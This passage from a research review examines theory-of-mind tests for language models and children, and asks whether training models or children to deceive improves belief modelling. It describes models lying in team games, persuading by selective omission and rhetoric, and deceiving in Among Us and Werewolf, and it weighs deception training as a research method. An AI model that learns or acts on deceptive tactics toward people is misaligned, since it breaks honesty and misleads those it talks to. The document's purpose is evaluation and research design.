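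Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) ran the largest comparison of models and people from this period, giving several kinds of theory-of-mind test to 1,907 human participants and to GPT and LLaMA2 models (*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*). Both people and models were close to perfect on the false-belief stories, including newly written ones. The GPT models again did poorly on alterations like Ullman's, but the 757 people who took the altered version also failed half of the alterations.

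This weakens the argument that anyone with a theory of mind finds these changes trivial. Strachan and colleagues could not tell whether people and models had followed a familiar script or overlooked a physical fact such as transparency. Either way, researchers need to know how people do on an altered item before treating a model's failure as evidence that it lacks theory of mind.

Strachan and colleagues also showed that a model's score can depend heavily on how a question is worded. In one of their stories about social blunders, Lisa tells her friend Jill that some curtains are horrible, unaware that Jill has just bought them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and in every such story the right answer is no. GPT-4 scored below people, mainly because it replied that the story did not give enough information. When the researchers asked whether it was more likely that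 the character knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every item right. LLaMA2-70B had outscored people on the original question, but further tests suggested that it tended to say characters didn't know, whatever the story.

### Balanced stories and reasoning models

By 2026 the dispute had moved from whether models can pass the standard story to how their answers change when the story does. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on 192 items, made up of 12 stories with 16 versions each. The main character either saw the object move or didn't. The question either used the word "thinks" ("John thinks the wine is in the...") or described an action ("John goes to get the wine from the..."). The researchers also varied which location the story mentioned first and which it mentioned last.

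Larger models did better on the false-belief versions and worse on the true-belief ones. The word "thinks" also helped when the belief was false and hurt when it was true. This pattern is clear in OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. This table shows the accuracy of two of its models at the end of pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

| Model | False belief, "thinks" | False belief, action | True belief, "thinks" | True belief, action |
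|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 13 billion parameters | 94% | 54% | 19% | 90% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion parameters | 98% | 83% | 35% | 75% |

Both models were nearly perfect on false-belief stories when the question used the word "thinks". But when John had watched the wine being moved, about four times out of five the smaller model still said he thought it was in the old place. Researchers who used only the false-belief stories would have missed this error.

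Kouwenhoven and colleagues explain this by how people use the word "thinks". "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" suggests that Bo may not have gone, since a speaker who was sure would say "Alex knows". A model trained on many such sentences may learn that "thinks" usually comes before a mistake. To test this, they measured how the internal activity of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model differed between the two wordings, then added that difference to the model's activity on questions that described an action. This raised accuracy on false beliefs and lowered it on true ones. None of the test stories were in OLMo 2's training data, so the model had learned a general habit rather than memorised the answers.

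Adults show a milder version of the same pattern, finding the true-belief stories slightly harder. The researchers caution that a learned habit could coexist with real reasoning about beliefs and interfere with it.

De Haan and colleagues studied reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before answering. They wrote new versions of Ullman's alterations in case models had seen the originals, then tested models including GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek R1. Most of the models solved most of the stories. Claude's average score across the 14 reported questions was 0.71 when it reasoned first and 0.50 when it didn't. The researchers attribute the gain to models finding the right answer more reliably, not to a new kind of reasoning about minds.

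No model fully solved either of two alterations, one with transparent containers and one where a flower sat on top of a suitcase instead of inside it. Claude's reasoning on the suitcase story described it as a "classic false belief task". De Haan and colleagues suggest that readers have to picture the scene to see the difference. But nothing in the story establishes that the character looks around the room before deciding where to search, so it is debatable whether the models were wrong. AI companies have since released stronger models, so these two failures may be out of date.

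Reasoning doesn't remove the bias towards false beliefs. De Haan and colleagues reproduce scores on a reworded version of ToMi, where GPT-4o, which doesn't reason first, got 38.5% of the false-belief questions and 80.5% of the true-belief ones right. The reasoning model o1-preview got 100% and 36%. Its accuracy was therefore 61.5 points higher on false beliefs and 44.5 points lower on true ones. Averaging the two gives a gain of 8.5 points, which could be mistaken for a modest improvement in theory of mind.

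### False beliefs, false photographs and copied variables

Behaviour alone can't show how a model arrives at its answers, so some researchers have examined models' internal workings. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (November 2026), Sahin, Webb and Frankland mainly studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and repeated some of the analyses on Gemma-2-27B, to find out whether these models have mechanisms specifically for beliefs.

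One study compared three kinds of problem with the same structure. In the belief story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and then the owner moves the truck to Juniper Lane. The question is where Alice would go to find it. In the photograph version, someone photographs the truck before it moves, and the question is where the photograph shows it. The third version uses Python code. After `b = a.copy()`, `b` keeps its old contents when `a` changes, whereas after `b = a` it changes too. Alice's belief, the photograph and the copied variable are all out of date, but only the belief is a mental state.

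The researchers then looked for the parts of the model that produce its answers. Language models process text in layers, and each layer contains attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another. The Qwen model has 48 layers of 40 heads, or 1,920 in all. To find out what a head does, they recorded its output on one prompt, inserted it while the model processed another prompt, and measured how far the answer shifted.

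To find heads that track whether a belief is out of date, the researchers paired stories that had the same correct answer for different reasons. In one, the truck moves from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue without Alice seeing, so she would go to Juniper Lane. In the other, it moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane while she watches, so she would also go to Juniper Lane. If a head carries only the answer, copying its output from the first story to the second doesn't change the model's answer. If it carries the information that Alice's belief is out of date, copying it should push the model towards Elm Avenue, the truck's old location in the second story.

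The score for each head is

(*E* − *J* after copying) − (*E* − *J* before copying),

where *E* and *J* are the model's raw scores for Elm Avenue and Juniper Lane as the next words. If the model preferred Juniper Lane by 5 points before copying and by 1 point afterwards, the head would score −1 − (−5) = 4.

The heads that responded to out-of-date beliefs were mostly in layers 29 to 35. A largely separate group, mostly in layers 36 to 46, retrieved the answer. When two stories differed in both the answer and whether the belief was out of date, the sum of the two sets of scores predicted the combined effect with a correlation of 0.98. This suggests that the model first detects a mismatch between a representation and the world, then uses the result to decide which location to look up.

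Mostly the same heads detected the mismatch in all three kinds of problem. Their scores on beliefs correlated at 0.76 with their scores on photographs and at 0.87 with their scores on code. Sahin and colleagues then took 22 of the heads and pushed their outputs in the direction that normally signals a mismatch. On belief stories, this moved the answer by 20.9 points when the direction was calculated from other belief stories, 23.2 points when it was calculated from photographs, and 15.6 points when it was calculated from code.

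Transfer was weaker in other combinations. On photograph problems, the direction from beliefs had 68% of the effect of the direction from photographs, and the direction from code had only 23%. The mechanism therefore seems to be shared across the three problems but not to work identically in each.

Human brains seem to handle these tasks differently. The right temporoparietal junction responds substantially more to false beliefs than to false photographs, maps or signs. The standard interpretation is that this region belongs to a system specialised for reasoning about minds. Sahin and colleagues found no equivalent in the models.

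If they are right, a model could improve at false-belief stories by getting better at noticing when any record is out of date. Training it to debug programs might do that. The higher score would still mean something, since anyone who tracks false beliefs has to notice when a belief no longer matches the world. But the model must first work out whether Alice saw the truck move, and the altered stories suggest that models often get this wrong. The standard story states who saw what, so a higher score on it shows little about whether a model has improved at working that out.

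Sahin and colleagues' results do not rule out additional circuits specific to beliefs, and their stories are regular enough that a model might still be using a very abstract template. They tested only first-order beliefs, in three story templates with two possible answers each, and did not test intentions, desires or beliefs that change several times. They also do not know whether the mismatch-detecting heads matter in more varied stories. In earlier work that they cite, GPT-4o scored 9% on stories chosen to be difficult, in which characters enter, leave, talk and move things in many different orders.

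### Controls for a training study

These objections matter more when researchers use the stories to measure the effect of training. A model that scores higher on Sally-Anne stories after playing Werewolf may have become better at modelling beliefs, but it may also have become better at answering in the expected format, keeping track of changing facts, or using a shortcut. The risk of mistaking these other improvements for better belief modelling is greater in studies that train directly on ToMi or Hi-ToM, because those models practise the plot itself.

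Different control items can separate these explanations, and the existing studies already supply most of them.

| Control | Example | Result that would count against better belief modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about facts | Where is the marble really? | The model improves just as much on these, so it may only be reading or answering better |
| A different answer format | A free answer instead of multiple choice | The gain disappears |
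| True-belief stories | Sally watches Anne move the marble | Accuracy falls as accuracy on false beliefs rises |
| A different verb | "Goes to get" instead of "thinks" | The gain appears only with "thinks" |
| Changes in what a character knows | The bag is transparent, or a friend tells Sam what is in it | The gain appears only on the standard story |
| Records without minds | An old photograph, or a copied variable | The model improves just as much on these, so it may have learned to track outdated information in general |

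Researchers would need to give these items to the trained model and its matched control, before and after training. They should report scores for true and false beliefs separately, because an average can hide a large change in each, as it did for o1-preview. They should also count a story as solved only if the model answers all of its versions correctly, as Kosinski did. Even then, this would show only that the model can state what a character believes, which researchers call literal theory of mind, not that it can act on that knowledge.

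True-belief stories are especially important for testing deception training. A model rewarded for fooling others will succeed most often in conversations where its partner ends up believing something false. It could learn to predict that other people are wrong, which by itself would raise its score on every standard false-belief story. Training a model to help a well-informed partner would not encourage the same habit. If the test used only false-belief stories, deception training could therefore appear more effective even if neither model had learned anything about beliefs.

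## Tests in which a model must act on what others believe

A model playing a werewolf might be able to say exactly what another player suspects and still not use that knowledge when choosing its next lie. A story test would miss this because the model only answers questions about characters. Other tests put the model in the situation and score its actions. They are closer to deception training, which also rewards a model's actions rather than what it can say about beliefs.

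### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

*Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes literal theory of mind, which is predicting what others will do, from functional theory of mind, which is adapting to them. Testing prediction is usually enough with people, because someone who expects an opponent to play rock will play paper. The researchers found that language models often don't adapt to the behavior they predict.

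They measured literal theory of mind by how often a model predicted its partner's next move. For functional theory of mind they used regret, the reward a player loses by not making the best response to its partner:

regret = sum over all rounds of (reward for the best response − reward received).

In rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1 point and a loss scores −1, the best response to a partner who always plays rock earns 1 point per round. Choosing at random earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1 point per round.

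This table shows results from 100 rounds against a partner who always made the same move. The third column is the regret each player would have had if it had always played the best response to its own prediction.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it had followed its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
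| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Llama-2 predicted its partner's move 92% of the time but played little better than random. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes this as a gap between knowing and doing. A newer model, Llama-3 70B, showed the same gap even when the prompt included the partner's actual next move. Its regret was 0.24 per round, about three times that of the simple program, which had to learn the partner's habits for itself.

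The distilled DeepSeek model, which had learned to reason before answering, had the opposite problem. It predicted only 64% of one partner's moves but responded to that partner almost perfectly. This success did not carry over to a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a partner that reacted to its moves. There it predicted 89% of the partner's choices but had a regret of 4.79 per round, compared with 0.25 for the simple program.

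Riemer and colleagues tested only open models, from the Llama, Falcon, Mistral and DeepSeek families, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Their measure also doesn't require an agent to model beliefs. A partner that always plays rock has no beliefs worth tracking, and the simple program did well without representing any. The researchers accept this because they define functional theory of mind by what an agent achieves, not how. A test of belief modelling needs a task where the best action depends on what someone else knows.

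### Persuading someone whose views are hidden

In the task from *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the speed of AI development and public trust in AI. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five.

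Suppose the persuader wants proposal A, while the target dislikes fast development, values public trust and currently prefers C. The persuader can win by revealing that A slows development and C speeds it up. But if it also reveals that B slows development and increases public trust, the target will choose B. The game doesn't allow false statements, so the persuader has to decide what to leave out based on what the target knows and wants.

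The target was a program that chose rationally from the information it had, answered questions honestly and volunteered nothing. When persuaders could see the target's knowledge and values, OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of its games and people won 22%. When persuaders had to ask the target for this information, people won 29% and o1-preview won about 18%, which was not significantly above the 10% that the researchers treated as chance. People asked about everything the target knew and wanted in about 40% of games, and no model did so in more than 23%.

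The sequel, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), found that a later model, o3, also did no better than chance against the program when it had to ask about the target's views. But when human volunteers replaced the program, o3 persuaded them more successfully than human persuaders did, though its lead was statistically significant only when persuaders could see the target's views. The researchers suggest that o3 succeeded through rhetoric, which had no effect on the program.

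A model rewarded for misleading people could therefore earn the reward through eloquence while learning little about what they believed. Whether such a reward teaches a model to track beliefs may depend on how easily eloquence persuades its training partner. Both OpenAI models are now well behind the best available, so current models may be better at asking questions.

### Choosing the same word as a partner

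Leaving things out is close to deception, but a test of this kind can also be fully cooperative. In the game that Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, two models each have a profession and see the same four words. They win if they choose the same word without communicating. Suppose one is a chef and the other a marine biologist, and the words are "knife", "coral", "fish" and "time". The prompt tells both players who knows what, and the best choice depends on it:

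- If each knows the other's profession, both should choose "fish", which suits them both.
- If only the chef knows the other's profession, both should choose "coral", because the biologist has no reason to think of "knife" or "fish".
- If neither knows the other's profession, both should choose "time", which has nothing to do with either job.

In these games, nobody leaves a room and no object is moved, so a model can't succeed by recognising the Sally-Anne plot. Rocca and colleagues ran 90 games with each of 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice in nearly every game of the first two kinds. When only one player knew the other's profession, most models made the expected choice 20% to 30% of the time. Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word 1 time in 16, or about 6%. When models failed, the better-informed player usually chose its own word or the shared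 one, as if each knew the other's profession.

The third kind of game was the hardest. Most models succeeded in 10% to 30% of games when prompted to think about what their partner knew, and almost never otherwise. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled without that prompting.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios and graded the models' reasoning, which may have biased the results in its favour. The researchers counted a match on an unexpected word as accidental, although the players had won. Still, a player in this game has to separate what it knows from what its partner knows, and the two players have no conflict of interest. A researcher could use the game as an honest training task to compare with deception training.

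### Telling, asking and lying

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) turns the Sally-Anne story into a team game. The player, a teammate and two opponents watch objects go into containers while people leave and return. One of them must then say what a certain container holds, and a correct answer earns that person's team 1 point. Before the answer, the player can pass with no penalty, or lose half a point to either tell someone what is in a container or ask someone.

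If an opponent swapped the apple in the bag for a ball while the teammate was outside, telling the teammate about the swap gains 1 − ½ = ½ point. If the teammate saw the swap, telling them loses half a point. The scenarios are balanced, so a model that always tells or always passes is right only half the time.

Ackerman tested 28 models and 10 people. When models had to act without reasoning first, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance, while the most recent ones matched people at modelling others. But no model was notably better than chance at noticing that its own information might be out of date because it had left the room while others stayed. When models could write out their reasoning in a scratchpad before acting, the best were nearly perfect at modelling others, and some also matched people at modelling themselves.

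Models were again better at identifying beliefs than at acting on them. When asked directly, six models answering without reasoning correctly named what a misinformed teammate believed 99.7% of the time. But when non-reasoning models had to decide whether to correct a teammate whose belief might be true or false, they chose correctly only 64.3% of the time. This rose to 97.4% when the prompt listed what each player knew and believed. Unlike Llama-3 in rock-paper-scissors, these models could use the information once they had it, but they had difficulty working it out from the events while also choosing an action.

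Adding irrelevant events to the scenarios barely affected the non-reasoning models' accuracy, but adding more changes in what people knew lowered it. This is what one would expect if the successful models were tracking beliefs.

The game also separates lies that depend on the listener's beliefs from lies told out of habit. Lying to an opponent who knows the truth can stop them scoring, but lying to one who is already mistaken wastes half a point. Models that reasoned first lied more and were much better at choosing when to lie. Ackerman found that the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than their predecessors, possibly because of character training. It would be useful to compare lies to informed and mistaken opponents after deception training too. If a model lied more to informed opponents but no more to mistaken ones, it would have learned something about beliefs rather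 than just to lie more often.

### Planting true and false beliefs

A model can also use the same actions to pursue honest and deceptive goals. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026), a model moves objects and sends characters in and out of rooms until the characters hold specified beliefs. To give a character named Liam a true belief about where the coffee machine is, the model has to make sure he sees it there. It can give him a false belief by letting him see the machine, sending him away and then moving it.

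GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform the human participants. People and all six models were less successful at planting false beliefs than true ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about a sixth as high for false beliefs as for true ones. Slater and colleagues point out that planting a false belief also requires controlling what the character doesn't see.

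This supports the argument that deception requires more belief modelling than honest communication. It doesn't show that models learn more from practising deception, since these models were not learning from the tasks. A model can even learn less from a harder task if it rarely succeeds, because reinforcement learning then has little to reinforce.

The researchers also turned each task into a set of questions about a finished story. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better at answering the questions than at planting the same false beliefs, but GPT-5 did about equally well at both. The gap between answering questions about false beliefs and planting them may therefore be closing in stronger models, at least in simple settings where the other characters do nothing on their own.

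### Four games in one arena

Opponents in full games talk, scheme and adapt, but this makes it harder to tell why a model won. The MINDGAMES arena, which is unrelated to Moore's persuasion task of the same name, uses four games with different demands. This table shows how often games in the final stage of the 2025 contest contained an error.

| Game | What players do | Intended test | Games with an error |
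|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | Two players secretly divide troops among three fields | Predicting an opponent without talking | 8.5% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Three players talk, then privately cooperate or defect, over several rounds | Building trust and detecting betrayal | 0% |
| Codenames | One player gives a clue and a teammate interprets it | Predicting how a teammate will think | 38.6% |
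| Secret Mafia | Six players argue over who belongs to the mafia | Sustaining and detecting deception | 50.3% |

The prisoner's dilemma has no errors partly because the software replaces every invalid move with cooperation. The organisers recorded what agents saw, what they did and who won in 29,571 games across both stages, but not what any agent believed about the others.

Rankings are most informative for Colonel Blotto and the prisoner's dilemma. In Secret Mafia, the highest-ranked small-model agent made errors in 4 of its 130 games, while its opponents made errors in 129. An opponent's error ended 61 of those games. Mafia games that broke off early lasted fewer than three turns on average, instead of the expected 8 to 12, which left little time to deceive anyone. As a rule of thumb, *MINDGAMES* proposes distrusting a ranking when more than about 30% of games contain errors and broken-off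 games typically end less than halfway through.

The deceivers also had the easier role. One team raised its agent's win rate as a villager from 16% to 60%, while its win rate as a mafia member stayed between 88% and 96%. A player that already wins about nine games in ten can learn little more from a reward for winning.

### Beliefs before and after a meeting

AmongUs-X, a version of Among Us, was built to test whether impostors win by deceiving the crewmates or in some other way (Mirakhor, 2026, *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*). In each meeting, every surviving agent states how likely it thinks each other player is to be an impostor and how it intends to vote, first before anyone speaks and again just before the vote. The 8,718 games involved 21 models from seven families, although the thesis's abstract describes them as 21 families.

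The measure of deception is how far crewmates' suspicion of an impostor falls during a meeting:

deception score = average over crewmates of (suspicion before − suspicion after).

If two crewmates' suspicions rise from 0.3 to 0.5 and from 0.4 to 0.6, the score is −0.2. When each model played against copies of itself, all 21 models had negative average scores, from −0.167 to −0.005, so crewmates typically suspected impostors more after a meeting than before it. Impostors still won 26% of these games. Against four crewmates, a lone impostor won 6.5% of games and a pair won 54.4%.

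Mirakhor concludes that impostors win by killing efficiently and surviving, not by changing what crewmates believe. This is plausible, but the score compares crewmates' beliefs before and after a meeting, so it can't isolate the effect of the impostor's lies. Crewmates also share real evidence in meetings, and a good lie may have kept their suspicion from rising further. The software also gave each impostor an alibi and a choice of three kinds of lie, so the games tested how well impostors chose and defended lies more than how well they invented them.

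Another study of the same game, *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026), had broadly similar results. Across 1,100 games, agents mostly deceived by being evasive rather than lying outright, and this rarely improved their chances of winning.

In 6,798 of Mirakhor's games, one model played the crewmates and a different one played the impostors. Mirakhor rated each of 20 models by its win rate in each role, then correlated the ratings with eight measures of play. This table shows the results, with the measure of coordination between teammates split into its two parts.

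| Measure | Crewmate rating | Impostor rating |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying impostors correctly | +0.81 | not applicable |
| Reducing suspicion of oneself | not applicable | +0.22 |
| Voting for the same target as teammates | +0.83 | +0.50 |
| Surviving while making progress | −0.44 | +0.47 |
| Giving one's true locations | +0.42 | +0.18 |
| Shifting the group's voting intentions | +0.39 | +0.01 |
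| Changing one's beliefs during a meeting | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Coordination: claiming the same locations | −0.42 | −0.12 |
| Coordination: spreading out over the map | −0.22 | 0.00 |

The +0.22 for reducing suspicion could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.10 to +0.42. Two more sophisticated rating systems did no better at capturing deception. Even the +0.47 for survival is unsurprising, because that measure counts kills, and impostors can win by killing crewmates. The role often mattered more than the model, since in 26 of 37 pairs of models the crewmates' side came out ahead whichever model played it.

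The evidence that agents' stated beliefs were well calibrated is weaker than it looks. In the games between different models, impostors made up only about 2% to 6% of the players in the calibration data, depending on the model. An agent that gave every player a near-zero probability of being an impostor would also have appeared well calibrated.

### Measuring belief modelling during training

Deception training may raise a model's win rate as an impostor just by teaching it to kill sooner or make fewer invalid moves, so a training study has to measure beliefs directly.

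AmongUs-X has much of what such a test needs, but its questions to agents are about who the impostors are, not what the other players think. Researchers could ask the impostor how much each crewmate suspects it, the kind of question Xiao and colleagues asked their defender, and compare its estimates with the crewmates' own answers.

Researchers can also design the incentives so that players can no longer win by following a simple habit. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) adds a Jester, a player who benefits from attracting suspicion. A villager who sees someone acting suspiciously then has to work out whether that player is a werewolf or the Jester trying to look like one.

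An impostor could become more accurate at estimating what crewmates believe and still not use those estimates, as Llama-2's play in rock-paper-scissors showed. An experimenter could test for this by running the same meeting twice, changing only what one crewmate had seen. If the crewmate saw the impostor leave the room where the body was found, the impostor should explain why it was there, but if the crewmate saw nothing, it should avoid mentioning the room.

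## Experiments that taught young children to deceive

Some young children cannot yet deceive, so researchers can teach them to and see what else changes. In 2018, Xiao Pan Ding, Kang Lee and colleagues published the closest human test of whether learning to deceive improves theory of mind. They found 42 children in China who showed no ability to deceive, with an average age of about three years and four months, and randomly assigned them to two groups.

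Both groplayed a hiding game against an adult on four consecutive days. The child hid a treat, such as popcorn, in one hand, and the adult chose whichever hand the child indicated. A child who pointed to the empty hand kept the treat. The researchers taught one group to deceive the adult and let the other group play without this instruction. According to the study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Learning to Lie Has Cognitive Benefits*, the children who learned to deceive improved significantly in theory of mind and in executive function (the self-control and working memory that people use to pursue a goal), while the other children did not.

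The theory-of-mind tests were separate from the hiding game, so this is evidence for the transfer version of the claim as well as the in-task version. But nobody knows how long the improvement lasted. In *Earlier false belief understanding predicts later lie-telling behavior in preschool children*, Wang, Gao and Shao (2024) point out that the children took the final tests the day after training ended, and suggest that the gain might have been a short-term spike from repeated practice at taking another person's perspective.

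The study was also small. In a simple comparison between two groups of 21, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference only if it is about 0.9 standard deviations or larger. Small studies that find an effect therefore tend to overestimate it.

### What the taught children may have learned

The adult in the hiding game believed whatever the child indicated, so a child could win every round by always pointing to the empty hand. This rule requires less reasoning about beliefs than the game with three boxes, where a liar did better by knowing which box the listener had looked into. The rule wouldn't help a child answer questions about Sally's marble, so the children who improved probably also learned something else, which may not have come from deceiving.

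The improvement could have come from the teaching. An adult who explains the trick by saying what the opponent will think is teaching the child about false beliefs, and the control group had no lesson of any kind. The taught children also had a way to win treats, which may have made them more eager to do well on the later tests.

Self-control is another possible explanation. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, explain that children have to suppress a tendency to tell the truth before they can lie. In a false-belief test, a child who knows that the marble is in the box also has to hold back that answer and say "the basket". Four days of pointing away from popcorn could make this easier without teaching a child anything new about beliefs. The taught children's executive function also improved, which fits this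 explanation but doesn't prove it.

Ding and colleagues write that deceptive behaviour may help when it calls for "goal pursuing, problem solving, mental state tracking, and perspective taking" (quoted in the University of Toronto's *Learning to lie has cognitive benefits*). A cooperative game could also call for all of these.

To test whether children learn more from causing false beliefs than from correcting them, the researchers would have needed a third group that learned to inform a partner. In this group's game, the adult might see the popcorn go into the child's left hand and then look away while the child moved it to the right. The child would win a treat by noticing that the adult was now mistaken and correcting the mistake. Simply rewarding children for pointing to the popcorn would not have been a fair comparison, because they already did that and could do it without thinking about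 the adult. The third group would also need the same amount of teaching and the same treats as the group that learned to deceive.

### Deceiving someone for their own benefit

No experiment with children has made that comparison, but one has separated deception from competition. In *A Cooperation Advantage for Theory of Mind in Children and Adults* (Tsoi, Hamlin and colleagues, 2021), 120 four-year-olds hid stickers under one of two cups while an experimenter's eyes were closed. She then asked where the stickers were and always chose the cup that the child pointed to. In the competitive version there was one sticker, which the child kept if the experimenter chose the wrong cup and the experimenter kept if she chose the right one. In the cooperative version there were two stickers, and the child and the experimenter got one each if she chose the wrong cup and none if she chose the right one.

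Children had to mislead the experimenter to win either version of the game. The younger four-year-olds won more stickers when the experimenter would share in the winnings than when she would lose, while the older ones did about equally well in both versions. The researchers found no such difference in the children's memory of the game or in a self-control test that required saying "day" to a picture of night and "night" to a picture of day.

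Tsoi and colleagues had not planned to test whether the difference depended on age, so this result needs repeating. They also measured how well children could already plant a false belief, not whether the game improved their theory of mind. Still, the result counts somewhat against the idea that competition produces the best belief modelling. If deception training does teach children about beliefs, it may work without an opponent who loses when the child wins.

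### Teaching honest children about beliefs

Ding, Lee and other colleagues had already run the experiment in the opposite direction in 2015, teaching children about beliefs to see whether they would start to lie. The Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others' Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie* reports that they again selected 42 children, this time about three years old, who had told the truth in all ten rounds of a hiding game. The children could win a sweet only by lying about where it was, and they needed ten sweets to get a favourite sticker.

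One group of children did exercises about mental states. In one exercise, they guessed what was in a pencil box, found that it held something else, and then considered what another person would expect to find in it. A control group did exercises on quantities instead. After six sessions, one every other day, the first group did better than the control group on theory-of-mind tests and was more likely to lie in the hiding game. According to the abstract of *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015), the effect lasted for more than a month.

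This is stronger evidence than the 2018 study provides for the opposite direction. The effect persisted, and adult attention can't easily explain it because the control children also had regular training sessions. Wang and colleagues also think the evidence that theory of mind leads to lying is stronger than the evidence that lying leads to theory of mind.

The 2015 result also fits Nguyen's warning that a stronger theory of mind can by itself make deception easier. These children had a reason to lie, and once they understood more about beliefs, they worked out how to do it without being taught.

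### Following children as they grow

Both experiments trained children over a few days or weeks. Other researchers have followed children for longer, without training them, to see whether those who lie more later develop a better theory of mind.

Zhao and colleagues tested 97 Chinese children three times, about four months apart, starting when they were just under four. Each time, the children had ten chances to lie in a hiding game and took five short tests of theory of mind. The researchers calculated how well each score predicted later changes in the others. A coefficient of 0.2 means that children who scored one standard deviation higher on one measure tended to score 0.2 standard deviations higher on another measure later, after adjusting for age, verbal ability and earlier scores.

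Understanding that other people can want different things predicted later lying, with a coefficient of 0.23. But 91% of the children passed the test of this understanding at the start, so the result depends heavily on the about nine children who failed. Understanding false beliefs did not predict lying, perhaps because only 10% of the children passed the false-belief test in the first round and 30% in the second.

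In the other direction, lying predicted only one part of theory of mind. Children who lied more in the second round did worse in the third at predicting how someone with a mistaken belief would feel (−0.29). Zhao and colleagues hadn't expected this. They suggest that more honest children may worry about the experimenter's disappointment at losing, and so learn more about such feelings. This is one result among many comparisons, so it is weak evidence that lying harms theory of mind, but it doesn't support the claim that lying helps.

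Wang and colleagues used a similar design with 104 children whose average age was four and a half at the start. In their study, false-belief understanding did predict later lying, with coefficients of 0.24 between the first two rounds and 0.26 between the last two. Lying did not predict later false-belief understanding in either period.

The second period was a poor test of that because the children had little room left to improve. By the final round, they averaged 1.88 out of 2 on the story about a moved object. The researchers added a harder, second-order story, but even children's earlier theory-of-mind scores no longer predicted their later ones. The first period is more informative because theory-of-mind scores were fairly stable across it, and lying still did not predict later scores.

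These studies are evidence against the idea that children who lie more in everyday life are training their theory of mind. They are weaker evidence about deliberate practice, because a child who lies in seven rounds out of ten shows only what they were able and willing to do that day, which may have little to do with how much they have practiced.

The link between lying and theory of mind is also weaker than the argument for deception training might suggest. Wang and colleagues cite two meta-analyses that found correlations of 0.17 and 0.23, which means that variation in one accounts for only about 3% to 5% of the variation in the other. The correlation was much stronger for keeping up a lie under further questions than for telling one initially. In the hiding game that Ding and colleagues used, a child never has to keep up a lie, because each round ends with one gesture. A werewolf may have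 to defend the same story over several in-game days of argument, so Werewolf could be better practice at belief modelling than the hiding game.

### Lessons about minds that don't reward lying

Researchers have far more evidence about teaching theory of mind directly. A 2016 meta-analysis combined 45 controlled experiments with 1,529 children, whose average age was a little over five. Training improved theory of mind by about 0.75 standard deviations more than control procedures did (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.89). The effect was larger in studies whose control group also did some activity, so extra attention from adults is unlikely to explain all of it.

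Some of the best-designed programmes use conversation. In *Promoting theory of mind during middle childhood*, Lecce and Bianco (2014) compared 45 children in a conversation programme with 46 in a control activity. The trained group gained significantly more in theory of mind, and the difference was stable over two months. In a subset of the children, the improvement was independent of changes in executive function, so self-control is a less likely explanation here than in the 2018 deception study.

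*Conversations About Mental States and Theory of Mind Development in Middle Childhood* tested the same kind of programme on 101 Italian nine- and ten-year-olds. In four sessions, one group discussed stories about what people were thinking, and the other discussed stories about physical events. The first group improved on similar stories and also on a very different task, inferring the mental states of animated triangles from their movements.

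The researchers tested whether the lessons worked by making children mention thoughts and feelings more often or by making them more accurate about which ones mattered. Only accuracy explained the improvement on the triangles. But the researchers left out 12 children whose scores strongly affected this analysis, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the children improved.

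These lessons do include deception, as a topic for discussion. In *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) worked with 66 nine- and ten-year-olds who had told the truth when an adult gave them a disappointing present, such as a rubbish bag. About half then spent four weekly sessions on stories about misunderstandings, jokes, persuasion and double bluffs. In one story, Zhang Jie hides the last chocolate, and when Wendi asks where it is, he names the blue cupboard. Wendi knows he doesn't want her to find it, so she has to consider whether he is lying or telling the truth because he expects her to think he is lying.

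The control group read about physical events. This table shows average scores for explaining characters' behaviour in stories (out of 8) and for telling and keeping up a polite lie about another bad present (out of 2).

| Measure and group | Before | Two weeks after | Six months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, lessons about minds | 3.88 | 6.47 | 3.81 |
| Stories, control | 3.88 | 3.52 | 4.12 |
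| Polite lies, lessons about minds | 0 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Polite lies, control | 0 | 0.21 | 0.44 |

Two weeks after the lessons, the trained group was more than two standard deviations ahead on the stories, but these were of the same four types that the children had practised. The trained children had also done writing and vocabulary exercises that the control group hadn't. Six months later, both advantages had gone, which is a reason for caution about an improvement measured one day after training.

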